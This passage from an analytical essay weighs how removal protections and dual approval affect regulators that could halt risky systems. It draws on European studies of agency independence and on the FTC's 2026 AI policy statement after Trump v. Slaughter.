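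Adding a second decision-maker reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a body wrongly clears 10 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly halts 10 percent of safe ones, and a second body, working separately, has the same error rates. If both must approve a system, a dangerous one gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. But both approve a safe system only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so wrongful halts rise from 10 to 19 percent. If both must agree before a halt, only 1 percent of safe systems are wrongly halted, but 19 percent of dangerous ones get through.

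In practice the gain would be smaller, because both bodies would rely on many of the same tests and make some of the same mistakes. Still, fewer dangerous systems will get through if a president can only add to an independent body's halts, and more will if he can only lift them. He could also use the first power to punish a company he dislikes and the second to do a favour for a friend.

Politicians can also correct a regulator by reducing its powers, as Congress did after the dispute over children's advertising. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) calls this "de-delegation" and describes strong conflicts between European politicians and regulators they had created, especially in energy and communications. De-delegation is a reasonable remedy for a body that keeps making the same mistake, but it is usually too slow to undo a single bad decision, and politicians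 can use it just as easily against a body that was right.

### The record of protected regulators

Much of this dispute depends on whether legal protection changes how regulators behave. Hanretty and Koop studied agencies in 17 Western European countries and seven fields, including energy, medicines and food safety. They compared each agency's legal independence with two measures of how secure its head was in practice. The first was the share of changes of government followed by a new agency head within six months. The second was turnover, which is one divided by the average number of years a head served, so an average of five years gives 0.2.

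They found that formal independence was an important predictor of actual independence by these measures. The rule of law mattered too, as did the number of political actors who had to agree before the government could act. But the measures have an obvious weakness, because a head who stays in the job for a long time may be independent or may just do what the minister wants.

In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined about 700 top appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more independent an agency was in law, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a governing party. He argues that governments that can't give a regulator orders try to choose leaders who will do what they want without being told. In scilog's *Between party politics and independence*, he says that governments "sought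 alternative ways of influencing matters".

He acknowledges other possible explanations, such as that independent agencies may attract less public attention, which makes it easier to give jobs there to party supporters. A party connection does not prove that a regulator takes instructions from the party. But his result fits well with Hanretty and Koop's, since a government has more reason to choose carefully when the person will be hard to remove. If Congress created a halting body with five protected seats, the president who first filled them could influence its decisions for years after leaving office.

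Ennser-Jedenastik also cites his earlier finding that legal independence protected agency heads with ties to opposition parties. In agencies with little legal independence, such ties made a head less likely to stay in office. Slaughter and Hanson, both Democrats dismissed by a Republican president, were in a similar situation.

Other studies are less clear about how much the law matters. The political scientist Martino Maggetti examined 16 regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Thatcher's *The third force?* asked whether elected politicians used their formal powers to control independent regulators. According to Ennser-Jedenastik, Thatcher found that a number of regulators in four large European economies had not faced large-scale attempts to politicise them, but did not test whether legal protection was the reason.

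These studies look at appointments, careers and political influence, but they do not compare a protected commission's decisions with those the same people would have made without protection. Ennser-Jedenastik notes in *Political Appointments and Regulatory Outcomes* that, outside central banks and high courts, there are hardly any systematic studies of how partisan appointments affect policy. Sotomayor wrote that neither she nor the majority "knows with certainty" whether *Slaughter* will make agencies more responsive or more oppressive.

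### The trade commission's AI statement

An early example came on 1 July 2026, two days after the ruling, when the FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft argues that an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly distorts its system's answers for ideological ends, and that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. The commission voted two to none to publish it, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, linked the statement to Trump's "goal of expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence" (FTC, 2026).

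In *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, Branch (2026) sees this as an early sign of how the ruling may change the agency. He argues that commissioners who know the President can remove them have a stronger incentive to follow his priorities, especially when they interpret vague words such as "unfair" and "deceptive". He concedes that the statement may reflect only the current administration's view of the agency's powers.

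The timing does not show that *Slaughter* caused the statement. In December 2025, more than six months before the ruling, Trump had ordered the commission to write it within 90 days. The remaining commissioners already had good reason to think he could dismiss them, because the Supreme Court had let him keep Slaughter out of office since September. They were also Republicans who may have agreed with him, and they might have issued the same statement even with full protection from removal.

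The commission also did not give Trump everything he wanted. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the commission's statement came almost four months late and argued only weakly against state laws. The commission said that state law gives way "to the extent" that it conflicts with federal regulation, but did not show that any state law does. Moriarty, who once advised the commission's previous chair, thinks Ferguson was torn between loyalty to the administration and his own record of arguing against federal override of state law. The commission may have formally followed the President's order while resisting part of its substance.

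A better test would compare many decisions from before and after the ruling, under presidents of both parties, at agencies that lost their protection and at the Federal Reserve, which kept it. Even then, researchers would have less evidence from a commission whose members all come from one party. Moriarty observes that the trade commission no longer has minority members to criticise its actions or confirm that they are sound.
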